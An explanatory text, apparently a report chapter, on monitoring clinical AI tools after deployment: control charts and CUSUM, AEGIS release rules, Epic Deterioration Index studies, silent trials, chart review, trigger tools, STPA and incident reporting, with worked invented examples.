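The threshold τ separates a harmful decline from one that is merely statistically significant, so hospitals have to choose it on clinical grounds. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose a procedure that first tests for a change in the data, then tests performance if it finds one. This saves effort, but if the first test misses a change, the procedure might not test its effect on performance.

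The main difficulty is getting enough outcomes. To measure a sepsis model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags) to within 5 percentage points when sensitivity is about 80%, a hospital needs roughly 250 patients with sepsis. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital must follow about 5,000 patients. A prediction of readmission within 30 days also can't be scored until the 30 days have passed.

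Whether monitoring detects a failure also depends on the measure used. Suppose a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis is used at one where 20% do, and sepsis looks the same in both. The odds of sepsis rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so every patient's odds are 2.25 times as high as the model predicts. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of 20%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of 49%. The model still ranks patients correctly, so a measure of ranking such as the AUC would not fall. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of kidney-injury models that continued to rank patients well while their predicted risks became inaccurate.

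### A worked alarm

A hospital that ran a separate test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, account for repeated checks by setting a stricter threshold for raising an alarm.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients a week, and 30 of them usually deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is therefore 30%. A standard control chart sets its lower limit three standard deviations below the average:

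30 − 3 √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 16.3

The chart raises an alarm if 16 or fewer flagged patients deteriorate in a week. This works well for detecting a sudden collapse, but the alarm depends only on that week's count, so a modest decline can go unnoticed for a long time.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls. If the hospital wants to detect a fall from 30 to 24, it can use the midpoint of 27 as its reference. When x patients deteriorate in week t, the running total is

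S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 27 − x)

The total rises after a week of low precision and falls after a week of high precision, but never goes below zero. In this example, the hospital sets the alarm at a total of 18, and the model's precision drops to about 24% from week 3.

| Week | Flagged patients who deteriorate | 27 − x | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 29 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
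| 4 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 25 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 21 | 6 | 20 (alarm) |

No single week came close to the control chart's limit of 16. With these settings, each chart gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 weeks. After a fall to 24, the control chart takes about 28 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM takes about seven. If precision suddenly fell to 10%, the control chart would usually raise an alarm about a week sooner than the CUSUM, so it makes sense to run both.

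The chart doesn't show what caused the decline. The model may have got worse, the patients may have changed, or doctors may be preventing more of the deterioration the model predicts. The data for week 8 may also arrive several weeks later, if it takes that long to establish which patients deteriorated.

### AEGIS: rules for releases and alarms

An alarm is more useful if the hospital has already decided what to do about it. AEGIS, a framework from Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, uses fixed rules to turn monitoring results into decisions. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues first described it in March in *AEGIS* (2026), and according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, it appeared in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October. US and European rules let manufacturers plan some updates in advance, and AEGIS is meant to provide the thresholds and records required for such plans.

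In each round, AEGIS retrains the model on newly collected data and tests the new version on a fixed set of patients whom it never uses for training. In the March version, a sepsis model goes through these checks in order, and the first that applies decides what happens to the new version:

1. Reject it if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves unflagged) is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
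3. Approve it with extra monitoring if at least 30% but less than 70% of 34 key inputs have changed, or if there is a concern about fairness or explainability.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the version already in use if that version's sensitivity on new patients is below 0.65, if this sensitivity is 0.02 to 0.03 lower than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the key inputs have changed. It can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time.

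Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on 11 rounds of intensive-care data. The first six rounds used data from real patients at one hospital and ended in approval. The researchers designed the later rounds to trigger every kind of decision.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity on fixed test set | Key inputs changed | New version | Alarm about old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Approved with extra monitoring | No |
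| 7 | Original hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with distorted values | 0.697 | 100% | Approved | Yes |
| 9 | Original hospital | 0.824 | 3% | Approved | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 100% | Rejected | Yes |

AEGIS's approval in round 8 seems to break its stated rules. The new version's sensitivity was 0.026 below the first approved version's 0.723, and the limit is 0.015. A smaller fall had triggered clinical review in round 7. The drift thresholds also leave a gap. If 80% of the inputs changed, that would be above the range that triggers extra monitoring but below the level that triggers an alarm, so AEGIS could approve a new version unconditionally.

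The limit of 0.015 is also very tight for a test of this size. The fixed test set has 4,067 patients, of whom about 360 would have sepsis if the rate is the same as in the first training data. A fall of 0.015 in sensitivity would then mean missing five or six more patients with sepsis. Sensitivity varied by twice that amount (0.723 to 0.753) over the first six rounds, when no drift was detected. Afdideh and colleagues describe all the thresholds as illustrative and recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples.

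The AUC fell only from 0.922 in the first round to 0.912 in round 10, although by then the model was missing more than half of the sepsis cases. A hospital that tracked only the AUC could have overlooked the drop in sensitivity.

A second experiment, on outlining brain tumours, shows the difficulty of choosing a fixed test set. The fixed set contained scans taken after treatment. As the researchers added more scans from before surgery to the training data, the model's score on new scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, while its score on the fixed set fell from 0.742 to 0.707. AEGIS rejected these later versions of the model. Rejecting them is right for a hospital that mainly scans patients after treatment, but one that mostly scans them before surgery might be better off with a rejected version.

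### When successful treatment looks like a failing model

Suppose again that a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. Only 15 flagged patients now deteriorate, so observed precision falls from 30% to 15%, although the model hasn't changed:

observed precision = true precision × (1 − share of deteriorations prevented)

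A precision of 15% could equally come from a model that had become half as good and a treatment that did nothing. In either case, the CUSUM chart would add about 12 points a week and usually raise an alarm in the second week.

Treatment also distorts measured sensitivity. If another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged, the model's true sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%. After treatment, it appears to be 15/35, or 43%. If developers then retrain the model on these outcomes, it may rate the kind of patients it used to flag as fairly low-risk and stop flagging them.

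Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. According to The Hospitalist, the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used score from the medical records company Epic, predicts a combined outcome that includes calls to a rapid response team. If an alert automatically summons that team and the hospital counts the visit as a deterioration, the prediction is recorded as correct whether or not the patient's condition worsened.

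### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced the index in 11 hospitals and sent alerts directly to rapid response teams' phones when a patient's score exceeded 60. A study in NEJM AI covered 23,132 patients. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after.

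If the hospitals had judged the index only by how many flagged patients died, this would have appeared as a drop in precision, and the model would have seemed to be getting worse even though the programme may have saved lives. They therefore needed to track patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. If precision and deaths among all patients fall together, treatment is a plausible explanation, but if only precision falls, the model may be getting worse.

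The study compares two periods, so other changes between them, such as staffing, new treatments or a milder flu season, could have contributed to the fall in deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. This suggests that high-risk patients in the later period were somewhat less ill to begin with, and adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

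The rollout could also have changed who counted as high-risk. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have scores above 60 before the rollout, and 231 of them die. Afterwards, nurses measure vital signs more often, so another 400 patients with milder illness cross the threshold at some point, and 29 of them die. The death rate in the high-risk group falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (260/1,400), although nobody's life has been saved. Tracking deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this problem.

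Even if the whole improvement was real, the index may not have caused all of it. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the improvement to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.

Evidence from a stronger study design is also encouraging for this kind of programme. At Stanford, the system sent an alert when the index reached 65. Patients just above and just below that score should be similar apart from the alert, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them, a method called regression discontinuity. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, which covered 9,938 patients, the alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in rapid-response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac or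 respiratory arrests. The result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, and some of the fall could reflect staff changing when they called the rapid-response team.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a different early-warning system that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. Both groups of units operated at the same time, so a milder flu season could not explain the difference.

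### Correcting for treatment

The clearest way to measure a model's true precision is to withhold some alerts at random and track what happens to those patients. In the example with 30% precision, a hospital would need to withhold about 320 alerts to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points. If the hospital had 100 alerts a week and withheld 5% of them, this would take more than a year. About 48 patients would deteriorate who would have been fine with an alert.

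Randomly withholding alerts is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help. If the whole improvement at RWJBarnabas came from the programme, withholding it from 320 high-risk patients would lead to about 14 extra deaths. Random withholding is easier to defend when nobody knows whether an alert helps, as with patients who have borderline scores, but the results then apply only to those patients. A silent trial before launch gives a clean baseline without withholding an existing service, but the baseline gradually goes out of date.

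A hospital could instead examine only the flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from this simple approach. Its weakness is that doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flagged patients have a 50% risk of deterioration and the other 50 have a 10% risk. Doctors treat 40 of the sicker patients and ten of the others.

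| | Untreated patients | Deteriorate | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Less sick | 40 | 4 | 1.25 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 9 | | 100 | 30 |

Only 9 of the 50 untreated patients deteriorate, so precision appears to be 18%. Causal adjustment corrects this by giving each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a similar patient goes untreated. One in five of the sicker patients went untreated, so each untreated one counts as five patients. The weighted precision is 30%, which is the true value.

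The adjusted figure is fragile because half of it comes from ten people. If one more of them had deteriorated, the estimate would have been 35%. The method also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors noticed that some patients looked grey and sweaty but nobody wrote it down, the weights would be wrong.

The unadjusted 18% could still serve as a baseline for a control chart, as long as doctors keep choosing which patients to treat in the same way. But if they come to trust the model more and treat 45 of the 50 sicker patients, precision among the untreated falls to about 14% even though the model hasn't changed. If they treat all 50, no untreated patients remain to represent the sicker group, and weighting can't fix that. Feng and colleagues used simulations to examine how such over-trust may delay detection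 of a real decline.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses the same problem for a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, where high-risk patients get more follow-up after discharge. A hospital could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing an outcome that treatment can't change. For example, independent clinicians could judge whether each alert was justified by the information available at the time. This doesn't require withholding care, but it takes clinicians' time and relies on their opinions instead of patients' outcomes.

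## How are failures found when nobody knew what to measure?

Suppose a system is right for 95% of patients, and then something changes that lowers its accuracy to 45% for one patient in 100. For those patients it is now wrong more often than right, but overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, reviewers would have to check about 31,000 cases from before the change and as many from after it:

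7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.945 × 0.055) / 0.005² ≈ 31,000

Among the affected patients accuracy falls by 50 points, so about ten cases from each period would do:

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.5² ≈ 9

But reviewers can pick those ten only if they know which patients to look at. Testing every possible group would produce too many false alarms. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, such as "over 75" or "takes an anticoagulant", there are 760 groups defined by two characteristics, and testing each at the 5% level would give about 38 false alarms. The characteristic that matters may also be missing from the data. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which mismeasured low oxygen levels in Black patients for decades while their overall performance looked fine. Automatic drift tests can miss such failures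 too, because performance can fall when the workflow changes even if the patients hardly change, as *Validation is not enough* reports.

It helps to read the errors instead of counting them. In the example of 10,000 patients, the affected group has 100 members and 55 errors, and everyone else has 495 errors. The group makes up 1% of patients but 10% of errors, so someone who reads 50 errors will find about five from this group and may notice what they have in common. Most of the methods below are ways of choosing which cases to read.

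### Silent trials and disagreements

After a silent trial, researchers can compare the system's hidden answers with what clinicians decided. The disagreements are the cases to read first.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran a model silently on 23,251 X-ray studies from a Taipei emergency department. The model had found 89.5% of the studies with a fracture on old X-rays, but it found 74.5% on live ones. Nearly all the old test images showed a fracture, compared with 2.8% of the live cases, so the earlier test could show little about false alarms. In the live trial, about three-quarters of the alarms were false, judged against the radiologists' reports. A hardware failure, which no test on old images would have revealed, also stopped the system for 14 days.

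In 1,357 studies, the model marked a fracture that the report did not mention. Huang and colleagues examined 11 of these in which the patient had also had a CT scan, and the model was right in seven. In the other four, it had mistaken the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a chest-tube marker and image noise for fractures. Hardly anybody designing a benchmark would think to test whether a model mistakes a bra clasp for a fracture. The 11 cases can't show how often the model was right across the 1,357 studies, because the researchers chose them for their CT scans and their clinical interest.

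A disagreement may also involve no error at all. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long silent trial at a German hospital, in which a language-model agent recommended treatments for blood cancers one day before specialists met to choose them. The agent agreed with the specialists in 53 of 64 cases. The researchers sorted all the disagreements in their study into eight types. In four of the trial's 11 disagreements, the agent had chosen a different treatment that guidelines also allow. When the researchers tested the agent on old cases from a second hospital, they excluded 87 for missing diagnostic information. This is an understandable way to get a clean comparison, but a system might also fail in unexpected ways on incomplete records.

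Much of the labour goes into software. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a reusable program for silent trials in pathology, which three institutions have used. It finds eligible cases, submits each slide to the model, retries failed jobs and records every step. Each site still had to build its own connections to local systems. Specialists then have to spend time reviewing the disagreements. Language models can do some of the sorting, for example by reading radiology reports to find the scans on which a brain-bleed detector and the radiologist disagreed. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), however, nearly 14% of the scans with discordant results had ambiguous reports, so somebody had to look again.

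The errors that typically go unnoticed are those that the model and the clinician both make. If the model and the radiologist miss the same fracture, the case counts as an agreement and nobody reviews it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for AI judges and recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of agreements without knowing the AI's verdict.

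### Reading charts at random

Random chart review can find failures that nobody has disputed. Reviewers draw a random sample of patients, compare the AI's output with the rest of each patient's record, and note anything that looks wrong. They can also review a sample of high-risk patients, such as those on anticoagulants, but should analyse it separately because its error rate won't apply to all patients.

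In the opening example, a random sample of 300 charts has an 81% chance of including at least one error from the affected group, but only a 49% chance of including two or more, and a single error is unlikely to look like a pattern. At five minutes per chart, the review would take 25 hours, and fully investigating each chart would take far longer. Most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, according to IHI's *AI Monitoring*, and most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

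A form speeds up reviewing but can narrow what reviewers look for. At Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians about four types of error (accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias), and the physicians reviewed 4.7% of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Fox and colleagues left their audit of three note-writing tools more open. They ran eleven searches, each for one known kind of failure, and a twelfth for anything else.

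Two of the tools described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. In one, the clinician had said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note described the rash anyway. The audit also found a failure that fitted none of the published categories, in which the clinician took back a treatment but the note recorded it as given. Fox and colleagues named this failure based on a single consultation where two of the tools made it.

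AI judges make it possible to review far more notes, but they work from criteria that somebody has written. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the criteria don't include follow-up advice, the judge may pass the note, even if it closely agrees with clinicians on everything else. If developers then keep whichever prompt scores best, the omission could become more common while the scores improve. This is another reason to read a random sample of the notes that passed.

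Chart reviewers can also miss an error that appears in the record they check against. The anticoagulant in the invented discharge case matches the old medication list, so a reviewer who compares the summary only with that list will see nothing wrong. Fox and colleagues could not have found this error, because they gave the tools only the consultation, not a patient record.

### Trigger tools

Reviewers can look for patient records that contain a trigger, an event that often follows an injury, instead of choosing records at random. Triggers include an order for an antidote and a sudden fall in haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). Usually a nurse searches the records for triggers, and a physician then reads the flagged records to decide whether care injured the patient.

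The evidence on trigger tools comes from hospital care in general, and it is unclear how well they would find injuries that began with an AI error. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. On average, 54.5% of the patients flagged by the most common tool, IHI's Global Trigger Tool, had suffered an adverse event, and the tool flagged 86.6% of the patients who had. Only about ten of the 75 studies that used this tool reported such figures, so the averages may not be typical.

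Individual triggers vary a lot in how often they point to an adverse event. In *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, a fall in haemoglobin of more than 25% did so 95% of the time, a transfusion 81% of the time and admission to intensive care 42% of the time. The full chart review took about 60 to 90 minutes per patient.

Triggers could save much of this labour in the invented anticoagulant case. The wrong summaries led to 50 serious bleeds among 100,000 patients who had stopped the drug. Suppose another 950 of these patients had a serious bleed for other reasons.

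| How reviewers choose charts | Charts per bleed caused by a wrong summary | Hours at 75 minutes per chart |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 patients | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Only patients with a haemoglobin fall or an antidote order (assuming every serious bleed has one) | 20 | 25 |

Such triggers would miss patients who took the drug for months without bleeding, or who bled and went to another hospital. They also work poorly for omissions, because a test that nobody ordered leaves no event in the record. Even when a reviewer finds the bleed, the signed summary may not show that software wrote the dangerous line. Flagging any new anticoagulant prescription within a month of an order to stop one would find some patients before they bled, but somebody would already have to suspect the problem to think of that trigger.

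### Watching people and asking them

An observer who spends a shift on a ward can see things that are not recorded anywhere. For example, a doctor might sign ten summaries in five minutes before going home, or copy a drug list from a relative's phone. The observer writes down what people do with the AI's output, where their information comes from and which steps they skip.

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe errors they noticed while trying a note-writing tool in their Dutch-language clinic. The tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. Any reader would catch these. A more worrying draft advised continuing chemotherapy after a patient had only described their cancer history. That advice would look normal in many notes, and the cardiologists noticed it because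 they knew decisions about chemotherapy weren't theirs to make.

Observation is a slow way to find rare errors. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day, an affected patient like those in the opening example would turn up about once every five days, and the observer would see an error about once every nine days. Observation is therefore better suited to finding the everyday conditions that let errors through than the errors themselves. People may also check more carefully when somebody is watching.

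Users' comments cover many more patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into a note-writing app. The doctors left 467 comments across 50,123 visits. After the researchers removed 77 that did not concern safety, the largest group (72 comments) was about wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

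These counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. The second-largest group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because of a single busy specialist. Doctors can fix an error without commenting, so the lack of a comment doesn't mean that a note was right. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that problems exist, and say that future work should add other data.

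Surveys and interviews can also reveal problems that nobody would report as an error. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen the tool invent information. One doctor said in an interview that when a consultation covered several problems, the tool sometimes emphasised the minor ones. Every sentence in such a note could be true, so a reviewer who checked facts one by one could miss the misplaced emphasis.

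For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 20 people who build, introduce or use healthcare AI in the United States. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes, and the team sorted the transcripts under 67 headings. One participant, a professor of medicine, pointed out that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows a correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

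In an invented example, an AI gives wrong advice to 5% of patients in both primary care and the emergency room. If follow-up corrects 80% of these errors in time in primary care but only 10% in the emergency room, 1% of primary care patients are left with an uncorrected error, compared with 4.5% of emergency room patients. A benchmark would give the system the same score for both settings. The professor's remark is one person's judgement, but it gives a hospital a reason to record how long staff had to correct each error.

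Interviews depend on what people noticed and remember. In the invented case, the woman's family doctor never saw anything odd, so an interviewer would learn nothing from him about the wrong line.

Simulation with staff lets organisers watch rare situations without waiting for them to happen. They write a scenario, have an actor or colleague play the patient, let staff use the real tool and then discuss what happened. The junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* were impressed by a note-writing tool in such a session but saw it produce misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague follow-up instructions. Preparing the scenarios and taking staff off the ward make each session expensive. The main limitation is that the scenario contains only the complications its writers put in, although staff sometimes respond to them in ways the writers did not foresee.

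### When no part is broken

All of these methods start from something that went wrong, or at least looked odd. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, can start before anything has happened. Analysts treat safety as a control problem and look for combinations of actions that are dangerous even if every part works as intended. STPA is therefore well suited to the interactions that worried Perrow.

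The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a serious bleed, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, which instructions they give and what feedback they receive.
3. For each instruction, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
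4. Work out what could lead a sensible person or a working program to do that.

It might apply to a variant of the anticoagulant case in which the hospital doctors put the drug on hold instead of cancelling it, so that somebody will remember to restart it. The record system keeps held drugs on the medication list, as designed. The AI copies the list accurately, and the family doctor follows the hospital's summary. The patient gets a drug that could kill her even though nothing has malfunctioned.

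In step 3, the team would ask when renewing an anticoagulant is dangerous, and one answer is soon after a bleed. In step 4, it would ask why a careful doctor might renew it then, and find that the summary cannot show that a drug is on hold. It would also find that the hospital never learns what the family doctor prescribed, so nobody there could notice the mistake. The hospital could then require every summary to give the reason for a hold and the date to reconsider it, before the mistake had caused a bleed and without estimating how often the problem occurs.

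The work requires several people who between them know the software, the ward and the family doctor's practice, and it can produce far more scenarios than a hospital can investigate. It gives no probabilities, so the team has to use judgement or other data to decide which scenarios matter. The analysis is also limited by how accurate and complete the drawing in step 2 is. If nurses routinely phone the pharmacy to get around a slow screen and nobody tells the team, the drawing will leave that out. Watching the ward for an hour would help the team find such workarounds.

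### Reconstructing a case without hindsight

Once someone has found a suspicious case, reviewers must establish what happened. Mui and colleagues adapt the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting in which surgeons discuss what went wrong without assigning blame. The person who noticed the problem records the clinical facts, the AI's input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what the clinician did. Investigators then add technical details such as the model version and audit logs.

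The group classifies the case in four steps. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, an AI recommends a common antibiotic to an older patient who takes warfarin, and the antibiotic strengthens the warfarin's effect. The trigger is the choice of an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, and the mechanism is that the AI did not account for the interaction. The effect on care is a recommendation that raises the risk of bleeding. The corrective actions include an automatic interaction check and review by a pharmacist, and a named person has to make sure they happen.

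Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five such cases. This is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because the cases were simple illustrations and both reviewers appear to have co-written the paper. Reviewers would probably disagree more often on real cases with missing logs and several plausible causes.

Hindsight bias makes this work harder. A reviewer who knows that the woman bled will find the wrong line in her summary obvious, and may conclude that the doctor was careless. At the time, it was one of 40 lines in one of ten summaries.

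Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, propose a way to limit this bias. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only what was available by six that morning. They see records of patients who later had complications mixed with records of patients who didn't, without being told which are which. The hospital in the invented case could likewise mix the woman's summary with 19 others and ask doctors to find any dangerous entries. If few of them spot the wrong line, telling doctors to be more careful probably won't help much. A second group of reviewers should know the outcome, because knowing it can draw their attention to a danger that everyone else overlooked.

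Reconstructing what was known at each moment can also expose a failure that no summary score shows. Yang and colleagues cite a study of an early version of Epic's sepsis score. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers removed the predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, it scored 0.47. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from what doctors already suspected. An updated version's score barely changed in a similar test, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

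### From one bleed to a rate

The pharmacist who traced the woman's prescription back to her discharge summary has one case and a guess that the AI lists drugs as current when they are on hold. Measuring this requires defining the error, searching old records and checking the search. All the numbers below are invented.

The definition has to be strict enough for two people to apply it the same way. The hospital might count a summary if a doctor had stopped or paused an anticoagulant, nobody had restarted it by discharge, and the AI's draft listed it as current without saying it was on hold. The hospital also has to decide in advance how to count awkward cases, such as a patient who switched from one anticoagulant to another. These choices can change the results. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a change of instructions alone moved the share of errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

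In the past year the AI drafted 40,000 summaries. The denominator is the 800 written for patients whose anticoagulant was on hold. A simple program searches the list of current medicines in these drafts for anticoagulant names and flags 60 drafts. Two pharmacists read the 60 and confirm 36 as errors. The other 24 include drafts for patients who had switched drugs and drafts that mentioned the hold further down.

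The program may also have missed some errors, so the pharmacists read a random 100 of the 740 drafts it did not flag. They find one more, in which the AI used a brand name that the program didn't recognise. The estimated total is

36 + 740 × (1/100) ≈ 43

which is 5.4% of 800. But one error in 100 drafts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.4% among the unflagged drafts, so the total could be anywhere from 37 to about 76, or 4.6% to 9.5%. At five minutes each, reading the remaining 640 drafts would take about 53 hours and remove this uncertainty. Adding the brand name to the program and running it again would be a cheaper first step.

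The hospital can then follow the 37 errors it has confirmed through the rest of the chain, as long as the records exist.

| Question | Records needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whose anticoagulant was on hold at discharge? | Orders to stop, pause and restart drugs, with times | 800 patients |
| Did the AI list it as current? | The unedited draft, the data the AI received and the version in use | 37 confirmed |
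| Did the doctor leave the error in? | The signed summary, linked to its draft | 15 of 37 |
| Did somebody renew the drug? | Prescriptions, including those from outside the hospital | 4 of 15 |
| Did the patient bleed? | Tests and admissions at any hospital | 1 of 4 |

The result in the last row isn't a usable rate. The woman's bleed prompted the search, so the hospital was certain to find at least one bleed. To estimate the risk, the hospital would need patients from another period or another hospital, or older studies of the drug.

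The 5.4% also doesn't show that the AI made matters worse, because doctors who write their own summaries copy old lists too. To check, the hospital can apply the same definition to summaries from the year before it introduced the tool. If 3% of those had the error, the AI probably added to an existing problem. If none did, the AI is the more likely cause. Either way, the hospital can now repeat the count every month and plant the same fault in tests of the next version.

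Missing records can stop such a search at any row. If the hospital keeps only signed summaries, it can't tell whether the doctor typed an error or missed one the AI made. A database that stores only the latest medication list can't show which list the AI read at the time, and Yang and colleagues warn against using final values in place of earlier ones. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three tools they tested, so they could only report the dates of the notes. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* cites a finding that commercial note-writing tools follow no common standard for handling recordings, transcripts and notes.

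Other systems show that better records are feasible. Campanella and colleagues' program stores the slide, model version, result and any error for each run, so researchers can later work out what the system did and where it failed. Korom and colleagues saved the alerts hidden in the control group, so when staff reported safety problems, reviewers could check whether an alert might have helped. They concluded that it might have in three of the five reports from that group. Mui and colleagues recommend treating a missing log as a weakness for the hospital to fix.

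### Is this only anecdotal evidence?

A sceptic could object that the search began with one story. Memorable cases attract attention, and a hospital that investigates each one may neglect a duller problem that hurts more people. Anyone who reads enough charts will also find coincidences that look like patterns.

The objection is right about frequency. One bleed can't show whether the AI makes this error in 5% of summaries or 0.05%, and 72 comments about medication can't show that one tool is more dangerous than another. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, which is sometimes what a hospital needs to know. The woman's summary would refute any claim by the supplier that its software never lists a stopped drug as current. The retracted treatment reported by Fox and colleagues appeared in only one consultation, but two separate products made the same mistake,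 so it is unlikely to be a random slip by one of them.

A pattern may be a coincidence, so it is worth testing on records that did not suggest it. The pharmacist's guess passed that test, because nearly all of the errors involved patients she had never heard of. If the search had found no errors among the 799 patients other than the woman, the hospital could still have used the rule of three to put the error rate below about 1 in 270, provided that the search would have found any errors that were there.

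## What do incident reports and recalls reveal, and what do they miss?

The hospital in the invented case can now count how often its AI summaries list a stopped anticoagulant as current. Other hospitals with the same software will learn of the problem only if somebody reports it and the report reaches a person who can act on it. Incident reports are an inexpensive way to learn about failures at thousands of sites, including failures that no tester imagined, but they are poor evidence of how often a failure happens or whether AI caused it.

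### How a report travels

The pharmacist who traced the woman's bleed might report it in the hospital's safety reporting system, but many similar cases would never be reported. Bleeding is a known side effect of anticoagulants, so most doctors would see no reason to report it. Joyce and colleagues add that staff do not always know which of their tools contain AI, so they may blame something else.

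After reviewing the form, the hospital's safety team can report to the manufacturer, a regulator or a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. A report to one doesn't automatically reach the others. The US nonprofit ECRI (2026) runs a patient safety organisation that has gathered more than 8 million reports, and it asks hospitals to use the legally required channels as well.

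FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* lists manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals as mandatory reporters for medical devices in the United States. Clinicians and patients may also report. A hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. As a result, many near misses are never reported outside the hospital.

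Manufacturers must tell the FDA about injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, but they often miss the deadline. *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) describes a study of about 4.4 million reports. Nearly 30% of them were late or lacked a valid date, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

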